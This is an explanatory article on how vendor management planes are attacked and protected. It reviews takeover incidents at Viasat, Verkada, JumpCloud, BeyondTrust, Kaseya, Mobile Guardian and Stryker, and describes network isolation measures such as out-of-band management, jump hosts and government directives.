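# Isolating and hardening vendor management planes against takeover

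## What is a vendor's management plane?

A management plane is the set of interfaces, accounts and software through which people configure, update and command a computer system. Most organisations have one for their own equipment. A vendor management plane lets one supplier, hosting company or managed-service provider (a firm that runs other organisations' IT under contract) command the systems of many customers. From a single console, staff at many suppliers can change the settings of customers' products, install new software on them, lock them or erase them. This makes large numbers of devices cheap to run and quick to repair, but it also gives anyone who takes over the console the same power over every customer at once. Security engineers have developed measures to prevent such a takeover.

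### Data plane, control plane and management plane

The word "plane" comes from network engineering. In home satellite internet, for example, the data plane carries the household's web pages and video calls between the modem and the satellite. Thousands of modems share the satellite's capacity, so the control plane, which is software in the operator's network, reassigns channels among them as traffic changes. The operator occasionally uses the management plane to restart a modem remotely, change its settings or send it new firmware, the built-in software that runs the device.

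*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis et al., 2015), a terminology reference for network researchers, distinguishes control from management by timescale, persistence and location. Control-plane updates go out every few milliseconds, while management actions happen over minutes, hours or days. Control decisions, such as the choice of a route, are mostly short-lived, but a management change stays on the device through a restart. Control has traditionally run on the devices themselves, and management from a remote central point.

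An attacker who takes over a management plane can send a hostile configuration from one central point to everything it manages, and that configuration stays in place until somebody removes it. The management plane's slower pace helps the defender, because waiting a few minutes for a second person's approval disrupts it little, while the same delay would cripple a control plane.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Haleplidis and colleagues conceded that central controllers blur it, and that algorithms were replacing most of the human work in management. Cloud companies also use their own terms. SC Media, a security trade publication, says the cloud "control plane" governs how customers' resources are configured and who can access them, which network engineers would call management. Microsoft lists a control plane, a management plane and a data or workload plane separately, and advises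 customers to limit the number of privileged accounts in each. Whatever it is called, an interface that can reconfigure, update or delete a system belongs to the management plane.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), the government's guidance for large and medium-sized telecoms companies, notes that one machine can have several management planes. Administrators can manage a server in a data centre by logging in to its operating system. The server usually also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that can power, reset and reconfigure the server whatever its operating system is doing. A defender who secures only the login leaves the more powerful BMC exposed.

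### Why suppliers keep command at a distance

The most obvious reason to have a management plane is that it saves labour. Help Net Security's *15 TP-Link Omada vulnerabilities let attackers hijack routers and intercept camera traffic* gives an example from Omada, a line of networking equipment for small and medium businesses. A team with 150 new wireless access points does not want to configure each by hand, so each device comes online, finds a central server called a controller, and collects its settings, credentials and firmware from it. A management plane can also be used to repair devices remotely. After an attack in 2022, the satellite company Viasat restored some customers' modems with over-the-air updates, but had to ship replacements where updates were not enough.

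Network controllers such as Omada are one main kind of vendor management plane. Device-management services are another, and probably the most familiar. Once an employer enrols its phones and laptops, an administrator can check their condition, push settings to them, and lock or wipe a missing one. Remote-support tools let a helpdesk employee see a customer's screen or run commands on the customer's machine. Hosting companies and cloud providers offer consoles for creating, resizing and deleting whole servers, and the physical machines underneath have their own baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

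Governments have begun to define parts of this business in law. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT under contract, by a provider that connects to or otherwise gains access to systems the customer relies on. The provider may do this on the premises or remotely. The bill containing the definition was due to reach its committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

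The definition doesn't cover every vendor that poses the risk. It excludes a software company that sells a product and then only sends occasional patches, and a maker of industrial control equipment that maintains and updates its own products, though either may still have a channel into every customer's systems.

### Why the management plane needs its own protection

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls the management plane the most powerful part of a network and therefore the primary target of anyone who wants to disrupt it. Much of the danger comes from devices accepting its commands as legitimate. A device can check that an order to erase itself came through the proper channel with valid credentials, but not whether the person who sent it was entitled to send it. An attacker with access to the console therefore doesn't need to install malware on the devices, and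 products that scan for malware may not detect the attack.

The 2022 attack on Viasat's modems used what Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) calls "legitimate, targeted management commands". It may also have involved malware, since the security company SentinelOne reported a data-wiping program in the same attack, according to Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack*.

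A management plane is also a risk because it reaches many systems. The UK government describes a "one to many" impact when attackers go through a managed-service provider, and Help Net Security likewise notes that whoever compromises a controller gains control of every device under it.

Attacks of this kind can also go unnoticed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns that intruders may remain in a management plane for years without visible effect on the network, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects "large-scale, low-noise attacks" from a compromised cloud control plane. Espionage and preparation are easier to hide than sabotage, because customers notice within minutes when their equipment stops working. By then the commands have already gone out, so a defence against mass disablement has to work before a command is sent or limit how many devices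 a single command can reach.

### The supplier's plane and the customer's account

A vendor's management plane is the set of systems the vendor uses to administer its platform. An attacker who takes over the management plane of a device-management platform may be able to reach the phones of every company that uses the platform. News reports often confuse this with the theft of a platform password from one company's IT manager, which lets the attacker wipe that company's phones.

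Responsibility divides along the same line. The twelfth principle in the UK government's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* covers the provider's own administration. AWS's *Principle 12* accepts this as Amazon's responsibility and says customers need take no action, which implies that there is little they could do. The customer remains responsible for how it logs in to and manages any cloud service it uses, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Protecting how you administer cloud services*. An attacker with one of the customer's administrative accounts can undo most of the protections the customer has set up.

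Some cases are hard to classify. A managed-service provider may hold an ordinary administrative account at each of 200 customers. Each is a customer account, but if the provider's staff can reach all 200 from one place, together they amount to a vendor management plane. Omada's controller can be a cloud service, or it can be a small appliance or software that the customer runs. When the customer runs the controller, the customer owns the management plane, but the firmware still comes from the supplier.

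### Four routes to takeover

The simplest way for an attacker to start taking over a vendor's console is to reach its interface over the network. Manufacturers design most management interfaces for dedicated networks, but a careless configuration can leave one open to the internet. *BOD 23-02*, a 2023 order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives civilian federal agencies 14 days after discovery to take such an interface off the internet or put a separate access check in front of it. The order covers routers, firewalls and BMCs, among other equipment, but not the web portals and programming interfaces of cloud providers. An exposed interface lets anyone on the internet try to break in, though they still need a password or a software flaw to take control.

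Hiding the management interface does little good if an attacker can take over an administrator's computer. Telecoms staff have long administered networks from the same machines they use to read email and browse the web. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls this "browse up" and now tells companies to stop doing it. A deceptive email, malicious website or infected memory stick can let an attacker into a machine that has access to the management plane. Strong login checks may not help then, because the attacker can use the session the administrator has already logged in to.

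An attacker can steal or misuse access rights without controlling anyone's computer, for example by using a password obtained elsewhere or by being an employee who already has access. How much they can do depends on how widely the supplier has granted permissions. Omada groups devices into sites, and all the devices at a site share one username and password, so a single credential gives access to all of them. Even read-only access can be risky. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cautions that network equipment tends to trust its management interface, and that an administrator with read-only access may find it fairly easy to gain the ability to make changes.

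The remaining route is a flaw in the management software or in its build process. Researchers at Vedere Labs, part of the security company Forescout, demonstrated a software flaw of this kind on Omada, Help Net Security reports. They guessed routers' serial numbers, which run in sequence, and used them to pose to the cloud service as new devices. A new device reports its firmware version to the controller, which did not check that text for hidden code. The researchers inserted a small program that ran in the administrator's browser, displayed a false "session expired" box and sent the password the administrator typed to a server they chose. Real attackers can also combine routes in this way, using a software flaw to steal an administrator's access.

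The build process turns a supplier's source code into a finished, digitally signed update. An attacker who alters the code during this process doesn't need to log in to the console, because the supplier will sign the malicious update and deliver it to customers.

### What each protective measure is for

Each of the usual measures has one or two of these routes as its main object.

| Measure | What it does | Route it should close |
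|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band management network | Carries administrative traffic on a network separate from the one under management | Reaching the interface |
| Jump host | Makes administrators pass through one guarded intermediate machine | Reaching the interface |
| Separation of management from the service | Keeps management functions on systems and accounts of their own, so that a break-in to the service does not spread to them | Reaching the interface from inside the service |
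| Privileged access workstation (PAW) | Gives administrators a locked-down computer for administrative work only | Taking over an administrator's computer |
| Just-in-time right | Replaces a standing right, which an account holds all the time, with a permission that expires | Stealing or misusing rights |
| Multi-party approval | Holds a command until one or more further people approve it | Stealing or misusing rights; taking over one administrator's computer |
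| Zero trust | Checks identity, device and permission at every request and gives no credit for network location | Reaching the interface; stealing rights |

The measures are meant to overlap. In *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), the US National Security Agency recommends a separate path for management traffic, so that infected user devices cannot interfere with the network's infrastructure, and says only dedicated management computers should have access to network devices. CISA wants the zero-trust check to run on a different machine from the interface it protects, because a flaw in the interface could otherwise disable the check. Zero trust therefore also gives some protection against faulty management software.

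The measures in the table protect the build process least. Nearly all of them control who can reach the console and what they can do there, but a poisoned update arrives with the supplier's own authority. Multi-party approval of each release would help only if the approvers could independently check its contents.

### A hypothetical supplier

A hypothetical vendor manages 40,000 devices for 400 customers, 100 devices each, and employs 50 administrators. Before these measures are applied, each administrator works from an ordinary office laptop and has standing permission to update, lock or wipe any device. An attacker who steals one customer's administrative account can disable that customer's 100 devices, while one who steals any of the vendor's 50 administrator accounts can disable all 40,000.

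Wiping devices through the console is much faster than restoring them. If the console can send 100 commands a second, wiping all 40,000 devices takes a little under seven minutes. If each device then needs half an hour of hands-on work, recovery takes 20,000 working hours, or ten weeks for all 50 administrators at 40 hours a week.

The risk also grows with the number of administrators. If each administrator's laptop has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* laptops is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Assuming, for illustration, that *p* is 1%, the chance is about 39% a year with 50 laptops and about 5% with five. The 39% figure is somewhat too high if one deceptive email tends to catch several colleagues together, but the company would still run a substantial yearly risk of losing control of everything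 it manages through one compromised laptop.

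## How have vendors' management planes been taken over?

Between 2021 and 2024, attackers took over management systems at six suppliers or at the service providers that used their software. In the attacks involving Viasat, Verkada, JumpCloud and BeyondTrust, they relied mainly on access they had stolen or found exposed. In those involving Kaseya and, apparently, Mobile Guardian, they exploited flaws in the management software. The 2026 attack on the medical-technology company Stryker was different because the attackers misused Stryker's own account on Microsoft's device-management service.

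Much of the evidence comes from the vendors, who often published while still investigating and had reason to describe the damage narrowly. Government findings, customers' logs and a later conference talk fill some gaps in the vendors' accounts and conflict with some details.

### Viasat, February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat bought the business in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for Viasat. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, described the intrusion at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. On the evening of 23 February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, somebody tried to log in to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that administrators used to reach the servers controlling the network. The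 first attempts failed, but hours later the attacker found a credential that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

The VPN led into what Viasat calls the "trusted management segment" of the network, and the attacker moved from there to the part that operators used to run the service. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, another account of Colaluca's talk, reports that the attacker first reached management servers in Turin that showed how many modems were online, and a few hours later reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems.

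The attacker then sent commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' flash memory, their permanent storage, so the modems could no longer join the network. On the morning of 24 February, Viasat saw modems across much of Europe go offline within about 45 minutes. Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000. The network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems at the time, so the attacker disabled at least a third of them.

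A separate flood of traffic made recovery harder. Attackers had taken control of thousands of modems and used them to overload Viasat's servers, which received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. Modems that lost their connection got no response when they tried to rejoin. Colaluca said this part of the attack required detailed knowledge of the network.

Ukrainian officials reported a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the invasion. The Record reports that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also malfunctioned, and Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, although it said a factory reset could fully restore the old ones. The United States and European countries attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022.

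Viasat's two accounts seem to conflict over the update system. In 2022 the company said it had no evidence that the attackers had used or compromised its standard processes for distributing modem software, or had tampered with the software itself. According to The Record's report of the 2023 talk, the attackers used an update server to deliver data-wiping malware. Both accounts can be true if the attackers used the server to send their own program straight to the modems, without going through the normal release process or altering Viasat's firmware. The 2022 statement is consistent with this because it covers only processes "involved in normal network operations" and evidence "to date".

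That reading is an inference, and Viasat may have learned more by 2023. CyberScoop's report of the same talk mentions only a computer system for communicating with modems, so the detail about the update server depends on one news report.

Viasat has not established how the attacker got the VPN credential. Colaluca said the attacker had not used a default password or a zero-day (a software flaw the maker has not yet fixed). He said the company had considered whether an insider was involved. In its 2022 statement, Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN appliance but did not describe the mistake. Colaluca conceded that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack.

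### Verkada, March 2021

Verkada sells security cameras that customers watch and manage through its cloud platform, Command, which also sends the cameras their commands, settings and firmware. In 2021 the company's support staff also had a server running the automation program Jenkins. Verkada's *Security Update* (2021) explains that they used it for bulk maintenance of customers' cameras, such as adjusting image settings when a customer asked.

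A configuration mistake had left this server open to the internet, according to Verkada's *Summary* of its investigation. Attackers got in and found administrator credentials that the support scripts used. They used these to log in to a web interface for support staff and engineers, which let them act as a customer's user. *Security incident at Verkada*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), adds that the credentials let them bypass two-factor authentication.

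The attackers had reached what press reports called a "super admin" account. Dark Reading's *Verkada Breach Demonstrates Danger of Overprivileged Users* says that more than 100 people inside Verkada reportedly had the same access, and that the attackers could view video from nearly 150,000 cameras. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, puts the figure at over 150,000 and says the hacker could view patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics.

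Verkada's own figure is far smaller because it counts only cameras that sent data to the attackers' browser, even if only a thumbnail image. That came to no more than 4,530 cameras at 68 organisations. The support server held images from another 29 organisations, bringing the total to 97 out of about 6,000 customers. The attackers therefore looked at no more than about 3% of the cameras they could have viewed. Verkada admits that its logs do not show exactly how much live video they watched.

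The attackers also ran commands on 25 cameras at six customers, which Verkada describes as basic reconnaissance. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company and one of the customers, published its own timeline in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*. It records a command run on a camera in San Francisco late on 8 March, followed by three downloads of archived video.

Verkada found no altered firmware or deleted footage, and checked the software on every device before and after restarting the whole fleet. It is unclear from Verkada's report whether the attackers could have disabled all 150,000 cameras. They controlled a server built to change settings in bulk, so they could probably have caused some disruption, but nobody has shown how much.

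Verkada learned of the breach at about 18:00 UTC on 9 March, 27 hours after the intrusion at Cloudflare began, and cut off the attackers within two hours.

The order of events is slightly different in the US government's complaint. According to a summary of it by the security company Duo, the hacker first got into a support account with administrative privileges, then used a flaw in the support server to gain super-admin rights. The government blamed Verkada for failing to take proper precautions during a scheduled server update. These remain allegations because the case was settled. Verkada agreed to run a security programme with outside audits and pay a $2.95 million penalty for unwanted marketing emails.

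### JumpCloud, June and July 2023

JumpCloud runs a cloud platform that more than 200,000 organisations use to manage staff logins and devices. Its chief information security officer, Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, reports that on 20 June North Korean attackers sent a software engineer a spear-phishing message (a deceptive message tailored to its recipient). The engineer downloaded malicious code to a company computer, which gave the attackers a developer's access to JumpCloud's systems.

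Two days later the attackers moved to JumpCloud's container orchestration system, which schedules and runs programs across the company's servers, and set up jobs to run later. JumpCloud's security tools raised an alarm early on 23 June, and staff revoked the engineer's access and replaced the passwords and keys they knew were compromised.

The attack continued. On 27 June, four days after the attackers had lost the engineer's account, security staff noticed that a job had started in the orchestration system. That same day, the attackers inserted instructions into a JumpCloud database, telling selected customer devices to download malware. Phan does not say outright that the scheduled job made the insertion, though the timing suggests it. If it did, the attackers had prepared the command while they still had access.

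The attackers put their instructions into the data behind JumpCloud's commands framework, a feature that lets a customer's administrators run commands on the customer's devices. They did not need to log in as any customer, so a safeguard that worked only at the customer's login page would not have stopped them.

JumpCloud discovered the insertion on 5 July, eight days after it happened. It had affected fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations. TechTarget reports that Mandiant, a security company that investigated the attack on one downstream victim, saw the intruders target stored passwords on Apple computers and information about executives and security teams. The intruders seem to have wanted information from a few chosen victims and to have had little reason to reach more devices. Phan describes no technical limit that would have stopped them.

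The clean-up affected far more organisations than the attack. JumpCloud made all its customers replace their API keys, the secret codes that let one program send commands to another. It also rebuilt the affected infrastructure and stopped releasing new code until it had checked that nobody had altered its software. Since then it has required several people to approve access to any data that could affect customers' devices.

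JumpCloud's July statement, *[Security Update] Incident Details* (2023), dated the phishing to 22 June and the first discovery to 27 June. Its September report changed these dates to 20 June and 23 June, and is probably more reliable because JumpCloud wrote it after the investigation had ended. JumpCloud said it had "extremely high confidence" that it had found every affected device, but it did not name the victims.

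### BeyondTrust, December 2024

BeyondTrust sells a remote-support tool and runs a cloud version for customers who do not want to operate their own servers. It first flagged a breach of the cloud version on 5 December 2024 and completed its investigation in early 2025.

The attackers used a zero-day in another company's application to access one of BeyondTrust's online systems in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. From there they obtained an infrastructure API key that also worked on a separate AWS account. They used the key to reset local passwords in the remote-support service, which gave them access to the systems of 17 customers, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025).

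The US Treasury was one of the victims. BeyondTrust notified it on 8 December, three days after flagging the breach. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate's banking committee, the Treasury Department (2024) said the intruder had used the stolen key to override the service's security, connect to staff workstations and read unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group.

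Government Executive (2025), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the intruders also got into the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers economic sanctions. The Treasury does not name that office in its letter. It says BeyondTrust's service had gone offline and that there was no sign of continued access.

The attackers had remote access to working computers inside the Treasury, and the published accounts describe only the theft of information. Taking the service offline stopped them but left the Treasury without the support tool.

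During the investigation, BeyondTrust found and fixed two flaws in its own software. An attacker could use the more serious one to run commands on the underlying system, while the other required existing administrative rights. CISA added both to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that BeyondTrust has not specifically explained what part they played in these attacks. The stolen key accounts for the password resets, though the attackers may have used the flaws elsewhere in the intrusion.

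BeyondTrust found no effect on its other products, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's WA SOC. These accounts name only one of the 17 customers, the Treasury.

### Kaseya, July 2021

Kaseya sells a remote-management program called VSA. Many of the buyers are managed-service providers, which use it to manage small businesses' computers. Some customers run VSA on their own servers, and others use Kaseya's cloud version. The 2021 attack reached only customers who ran VSA on their own servers, so it was a series of takeovers at separate providers. Kaseya found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any of its cloud customers.

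On 2 July 2021, Kaseya's customers began reporting that their computers were behaving strangely, and soon afterwards that they were running ransomware. The attackers had used zero-days in VSA to get past the login and run commands on the servers. They then used "standard VSA product functionality" to install the ransomware, according to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*. They didn't need to alter Kaseya's source code, and the company found no sign that they had.

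Fewer than 60 of Kaseya's more than 36,000 customers worldwide lost control of their servers. Because many of them served other businesses, the ransomware also reached up to 1,500 of those businesses. The victims included schools, medical offices and local governments, according to CIO Dive. The criminal group REvil claimed responsibility and demanded $70 million for a tool that would unlock all the victims' files.

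Kaseya responded by telling customers to switch off their VSA servers and shutting down its own cloud servers as a precaution. Restoration began nine days later, on 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*. In the meantime, many providers that had escaped the ransomware had to work without their main tool for managing clients' computers. On 21 July, Kaseya obtained a working decryption tool from a third party that it did not name in *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021).

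Kaseya already knew about at least one of the flaws in VSA, because the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose researchers report software flaws to vendors, had alerted it. Cisco Talos (2021), a security research group, reported at the time that the two were still working through the disclosure process when the attacks began. In its technical account, Kaseya does not explain how the criminals learned of the flaws they used.

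The figures of 60 and 1,500 are also uncertain. Kaseya gave them as upper limits based on what it knew in the first days, while Cisco Talos repeated them as minimums. Cisco Talos also warned that attackers might have broken into some VSA users' systems without installing ransomware, and Kaseya's count of ransomware victims could have missed those users.

### Mobile Guardian, 2024

Mobile Guardian makes a device-management app for schools. In Singapore, the app blocked gambling and pornography on pupils' tablets and laptops and limited their screen time. The company had three separate failures there in under five months, and the education ministry described them to parliament in *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application* (2024).

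In April an attacker got into Mobile Guardian's management portal because of what the ministry calls poor password management, and took personal data on parents and staff from 127 schools. The portal was for administration and could not change settings on pupils' devices, so the devices kept working. The company locked its administrator accounts and made every account holder choose a new password. By the end of May it had also tightened its login checks and fixed some software flaws.

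On the night of 30 May, a member of the public told the ministry about a possible flaw in the app. Officials could not reproduce it the next morning because Mobile Guardian had just released its fixes. In June, an independent tester confirmed that the company had closed that flaw but found others, which the company promised to fix.

An engineer entered a wrong expiry date in the Mobile Guardian app's configuration. From 30 July, some pupils' devices lost their internet connection and others stopped working. No attacker was involved, but the error shows how easily the people who run a management plane can disable devices by accident. Mobile Guardian corrected the error with an online update.

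Five days later, on 4 August, somebody gained unauthorised access to Mobile Guardian's platform and remotely erased customers' iPads in several countries, including 13,000 devices in Singapore. According to the ministry's first statement, *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application to be Removed from Personal Learning Devices* (2024), the affected pupils attended 26 secondary schools. The devices made up about 8% of those used by the country's secondary pupils.

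Mobile Guardian shut down its servers to contain the attack. The ministry sent more than 300 extra engineers and other staff to schools, and all the devices were working again before the end of August. About one in six had lost some data. Pupils could not recover all their data on fewer than 5% of the devices, because nobody had backed those devices up. Schools postponed tests and handed out printed materials while pupils waited for their devices to be fixed.

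The official findings do not support treating the August wiping as a continuation of the April breach. Investigators from the ministry and two other government agencies found a new vulnerability in Mobile Guardian's system, different from the password weakness behind the data theft. The ministry told parliament that this flaw "could allow an individual to carry out the attack", which is just short of saying that the attacker used it.

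The ministry also did not say who the attacker was, how many devices were wiped outside Singapore, or whether the flaw was among those found in the June test. If it was, Mobile Guardian had known about it for weeks. The ministry stopped using the app and took legal action against the contractors.

### Stryker, March 2026

Stryker, which makes surgical equipment and implants, manages its staff's computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that can also wipe them. On 11 March 2026 an attack on Stryker's own Microsoft environment disrupted the company's operations around the world. Neither Stryker nor CISA has suggested that the attackers entered the system from which Microsoft runs Intune for all its customers, so Microsoft's own management plane was not the target. But a single large customer may have tens of thousands of devices.

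A week later, CISA (2026) published an alert with contributions from Stryker and Microsoft. It confirms the attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment and urges organisations to protect themselves against similar activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software", meaning software for managing staff computers and phones. Its recommendations include requiring a second administrator to approve any wipe. This strongly suggests that the attackers used Intune to erase devices, but CISA does not say so outright or give a number of devices.

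Stryker confirmed that the attack disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping. Some operations planned for the following week had to be rescheduled because personalised implants were delayed, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). The company said its products remained safe to use and that it had found no malicious activity directed at its customers or suppliers. In an amended regulatory filing on 9 April, it reported that its factories were fully operational again and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings.

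News organisations went further than the official accounts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers had wiped thousands of company devices through Intune. Employees gave similar accounts, and several outside experts told The Record that the attackers had probably used Intune's own features. Cisco Talos also thought the attackers had likely reached Stryker's Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. Because employees and outside experts agree, the attackers probably did use Intune, though the experts were drawing inferences.

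The most widely repeated figure, about 80,000 wiped devices, has much weaker support. It comes from an unnamed source familiar with the attack, who spoke to the security news site BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel has reposted. The source said the attackers had compromised an administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator (an account with the broadest rights in a company's Microsoft environment), and then wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Some employees also lost personal data because they had enrolled their own phones in the company's system.

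The speed, about seven devices a second, is plausible. But later reports add little certainty to the story. Paubox's *Stryker Iran-linked attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, reports say* credits BleepingComputer for the figure. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* describes the new administrator account as a preliminary finding and cites another news site. Neither the CISA alert nor Stryker's updates from 13 to 23 March mention a new Global Administrator.

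The attackers, a hacking group with links to Iran called Handala, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries, MassDevice reports. The claimed number of erased devices is two and a half times the figure from BleepingComputer's source, and groups like this gain from exaggerating.

Stryker first said it had found no malware, and many news reports described an attack that used only Microsoft's own tools. But on 23 March the company said investigators had found a malicious file, which the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other systems. Stryker did not say whether the file had played any part in wiping devices, or how the attackers had first got in.

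## How is a management network kept apart from the network it manages?

A supplier can put its management interfaces on a network that outsiders cannot reach, which keeps most attackers away from them. It can build a second network or divide the one it already has. In both cases it must leave an authorised way in for its own administrators, and the Viasat intruder used such an entrance, the VPN.

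### In-band and out-of-band management

With in-band management, administrators' commands travel over the same links and enter devices through the same ports as everyone else's traffic. An out-of-band network carries only management data. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) explains in *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017) that congestion or a broken link on the main network can cut off an in-band administrator along with all the users, but doesn't affect an out-of-band network. DISA therefore tells in-band operators to give management traffic priority, so that some bandwidth is left for finding the fault.

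Organisations build out-of-band networks for reliability and security, and these two goals can lead to different designs. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) recommends in-band access as the normal way to reach a device, with the management network second and a serial console third, so that administrators have three ways to try during an outage. But a device that accepts commands from the ordinary network is not isolated from it. The NSA wants devices to accept management connections only from the management network, and warns against managing anything across the operational network without a strong VPN. A company that builds an out-of-band network but leaves in-band access open may therefore get little protection from it.

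### The path of one command

If a company follows Cisco's advice on remote access, an administrator who needs to change a setting on a data centre firewall from home first connects to a VPN gateway reserved for technical staff. The gateway requires a password and a second proof of identity. It gives the administrator's workstation an address from a range reserved for their team and blocks it from contacting other VPN users.

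The administrator then logs in to a jump host. The workstation has no direct connection to the firewall, so the administrator types the command in a session on the jump host, which records it and opens a second connection. A management router passes this connection over a private circuit to the data centre, where a management switch delivers it to the firewall's management port. According to DISA, a true management port does not forward traffic, so it keeps the two networks apart even though the firewall is attached to both.

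The firewall also checks the connection's source address against a short list of permitted addresses, then queries a login server to confirm that this administrator may run this command. If both checks pass, it makes the change and sends a record to a log server.

If the management port doesn't respond, the administrator can use a console server, which is wired to the firewall's serial port. The NSA recommends serial connections for critical devices even when nothing has failed. An attacker who has taken over a device on an ordinary management network may try to reach its neighbours. Serial connections block this because they don't carry network traffic.

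### Separate cables or shared equipment

Physical separation is the most secure design, according to the NSA, but it is expensive. Cisco, which sells the equipment, recommends two management routers, two management switches and a console server at every site, with at least two circuits from each router to other sites. A company with 20 sites would need 100 extra devices and at least 40 circuits. Cisco suggests saving money by reusing retired production devices that still have support contracts.

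Virtual separation avoids most of this cost by running both networks on the same equipment. Engineers can divide a switch into virtual local area networks (VLANs), which use numbered tags to keep their traffic apart. They can give a router separate routing tables for management and ordinary traffic, so that it has no route between the two. Between sites, they can send management traffic through an encrypted tunnel across a shared network.

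| Design | Main cost | What one mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Physically separate network | Extra switches, routers, cables and circuits | Often a single device, if its management service also answers on its ordinary port; more if somebody cables the two networks together |
| VLANs | Configuring and checking existing switches | Every management port on the VLAN, if somebody assigns an ordinary user's socket to it |
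| Separate routing tables | Configuring and checking existing routers | Every site in the management table, if the router copies routes between the tables |
| Encrypted tunnels | Tunnel equipment at each end | Any management traffic that the router sends outside the tunnel |

When management traffic shares equipment with other traffic, only the configuration separates them, and one wrong line can remove that separation for many devices at once. The NSA considers leakage the main weakness of virtual designs and recommends strong encryption, so that anyone who captures management traffic can't read it. But encryption doesn't stop a computer on the wrong VLAN from trying to log in, so each device still needs its own list of permitted addresses.

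Experts also disagree about what counts as separate. DISA accepts a private network service from a telecoms carrier as a dedicated link, although the carrier runs many customers' traffic over the same equipment. Cisco discourages such services for management traffic because of "potential security and complexity concerns".

### Services that join the two networks

Two networks with no cable or route in common can still depend on the same server. A login server used by both, for example, must have a connection to each. The NSA calls this kind of shared service a "hop point" and says designers often overlook it. An attacker who breaks into the login server from the office side can move on to the management side, sometimes without learning a password. In a "pass-the-hash" attack, the intruder steals the hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, and uses it to log in.

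Other shared services carry different risks. A shared log server is also connected to both networks, and an intruder who controls it may be able to delete evidence of the intrusion. A name server translates a device's name into its network address, so an attacker who controls the administrators' name server can send them to an impostor machine that collects their passwords. False time signals can make logs unreliable and disrupt certificates, which have expiry dates. DISA therefore places login, log and time servers inside the management network.

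Completely separating a management network is hard because companies want one list of employees and one place to remove someone who leaves. Cisco recommends dedicated supporting services for the management network but also advises companies to connect that network's VPN login to their central staff directory. An attacker who controls the directory might then add an account to the administrators' group. Requiring a second proof of identity makes this harder, unless the attacker can also register a new phone through the same directory.

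### What the US government asks for

The NSA's 2020 guidance leaves organisations to choose between physical and virtual separation after assessing their own risks. For either, the agency recommends encrypted protocols throughout, at least two dedicated management computers in case one fails, and regular checks for unexpected logins, restarts and settings. It also recommends a written list, by job title, of who must approve changes to the management network.

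CISA's directive BOD 23-02, issued on 13 June 2023, is compulsory. It also covers systems that companies host for federal agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA scans the internet for exposed management interfaces and notifies the agencies responsible. An agency that can't meet the 14-day deadline must submit a remediation plan within those 14 days.

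CISA's implementation guidance allows an agency to make a management interface reachable only from inside its enterprise network, only from a management network behind a jump host, or only through a separate zero-trust checkpoint. CISA prefers the checkpoint but accepts that disconnecting the interface from the internet may be a quicker first step. Using VLANs, firewalls or internal addresses counts as disconnection.

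The least demanding of these layouts still lets every computer in the agency reach the interface, including any infected through a phishing email. An agency can therefore comply with the directive and still fall well short of the NSA's advice. The directive also has little effect on vendor consoles like those Verkada and JumpCloud ran, because CISA considers it unlikely to cover software delivered as an online service.

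CISA committed to reviewing the directive within two years, by June 2025, and updating it as needed. As of November 2025, the published text showed no revision. A later directive, BOD 26-02, deals instead with routers, firewalls and similar equipment that manufacturers no longer support, according to a joint fact sheet from the UK's NCSC and its partners. The NSA's guidance is labeled version 1.0, though the agency may have since addressed the same subject under another title.

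### The computer inside the server

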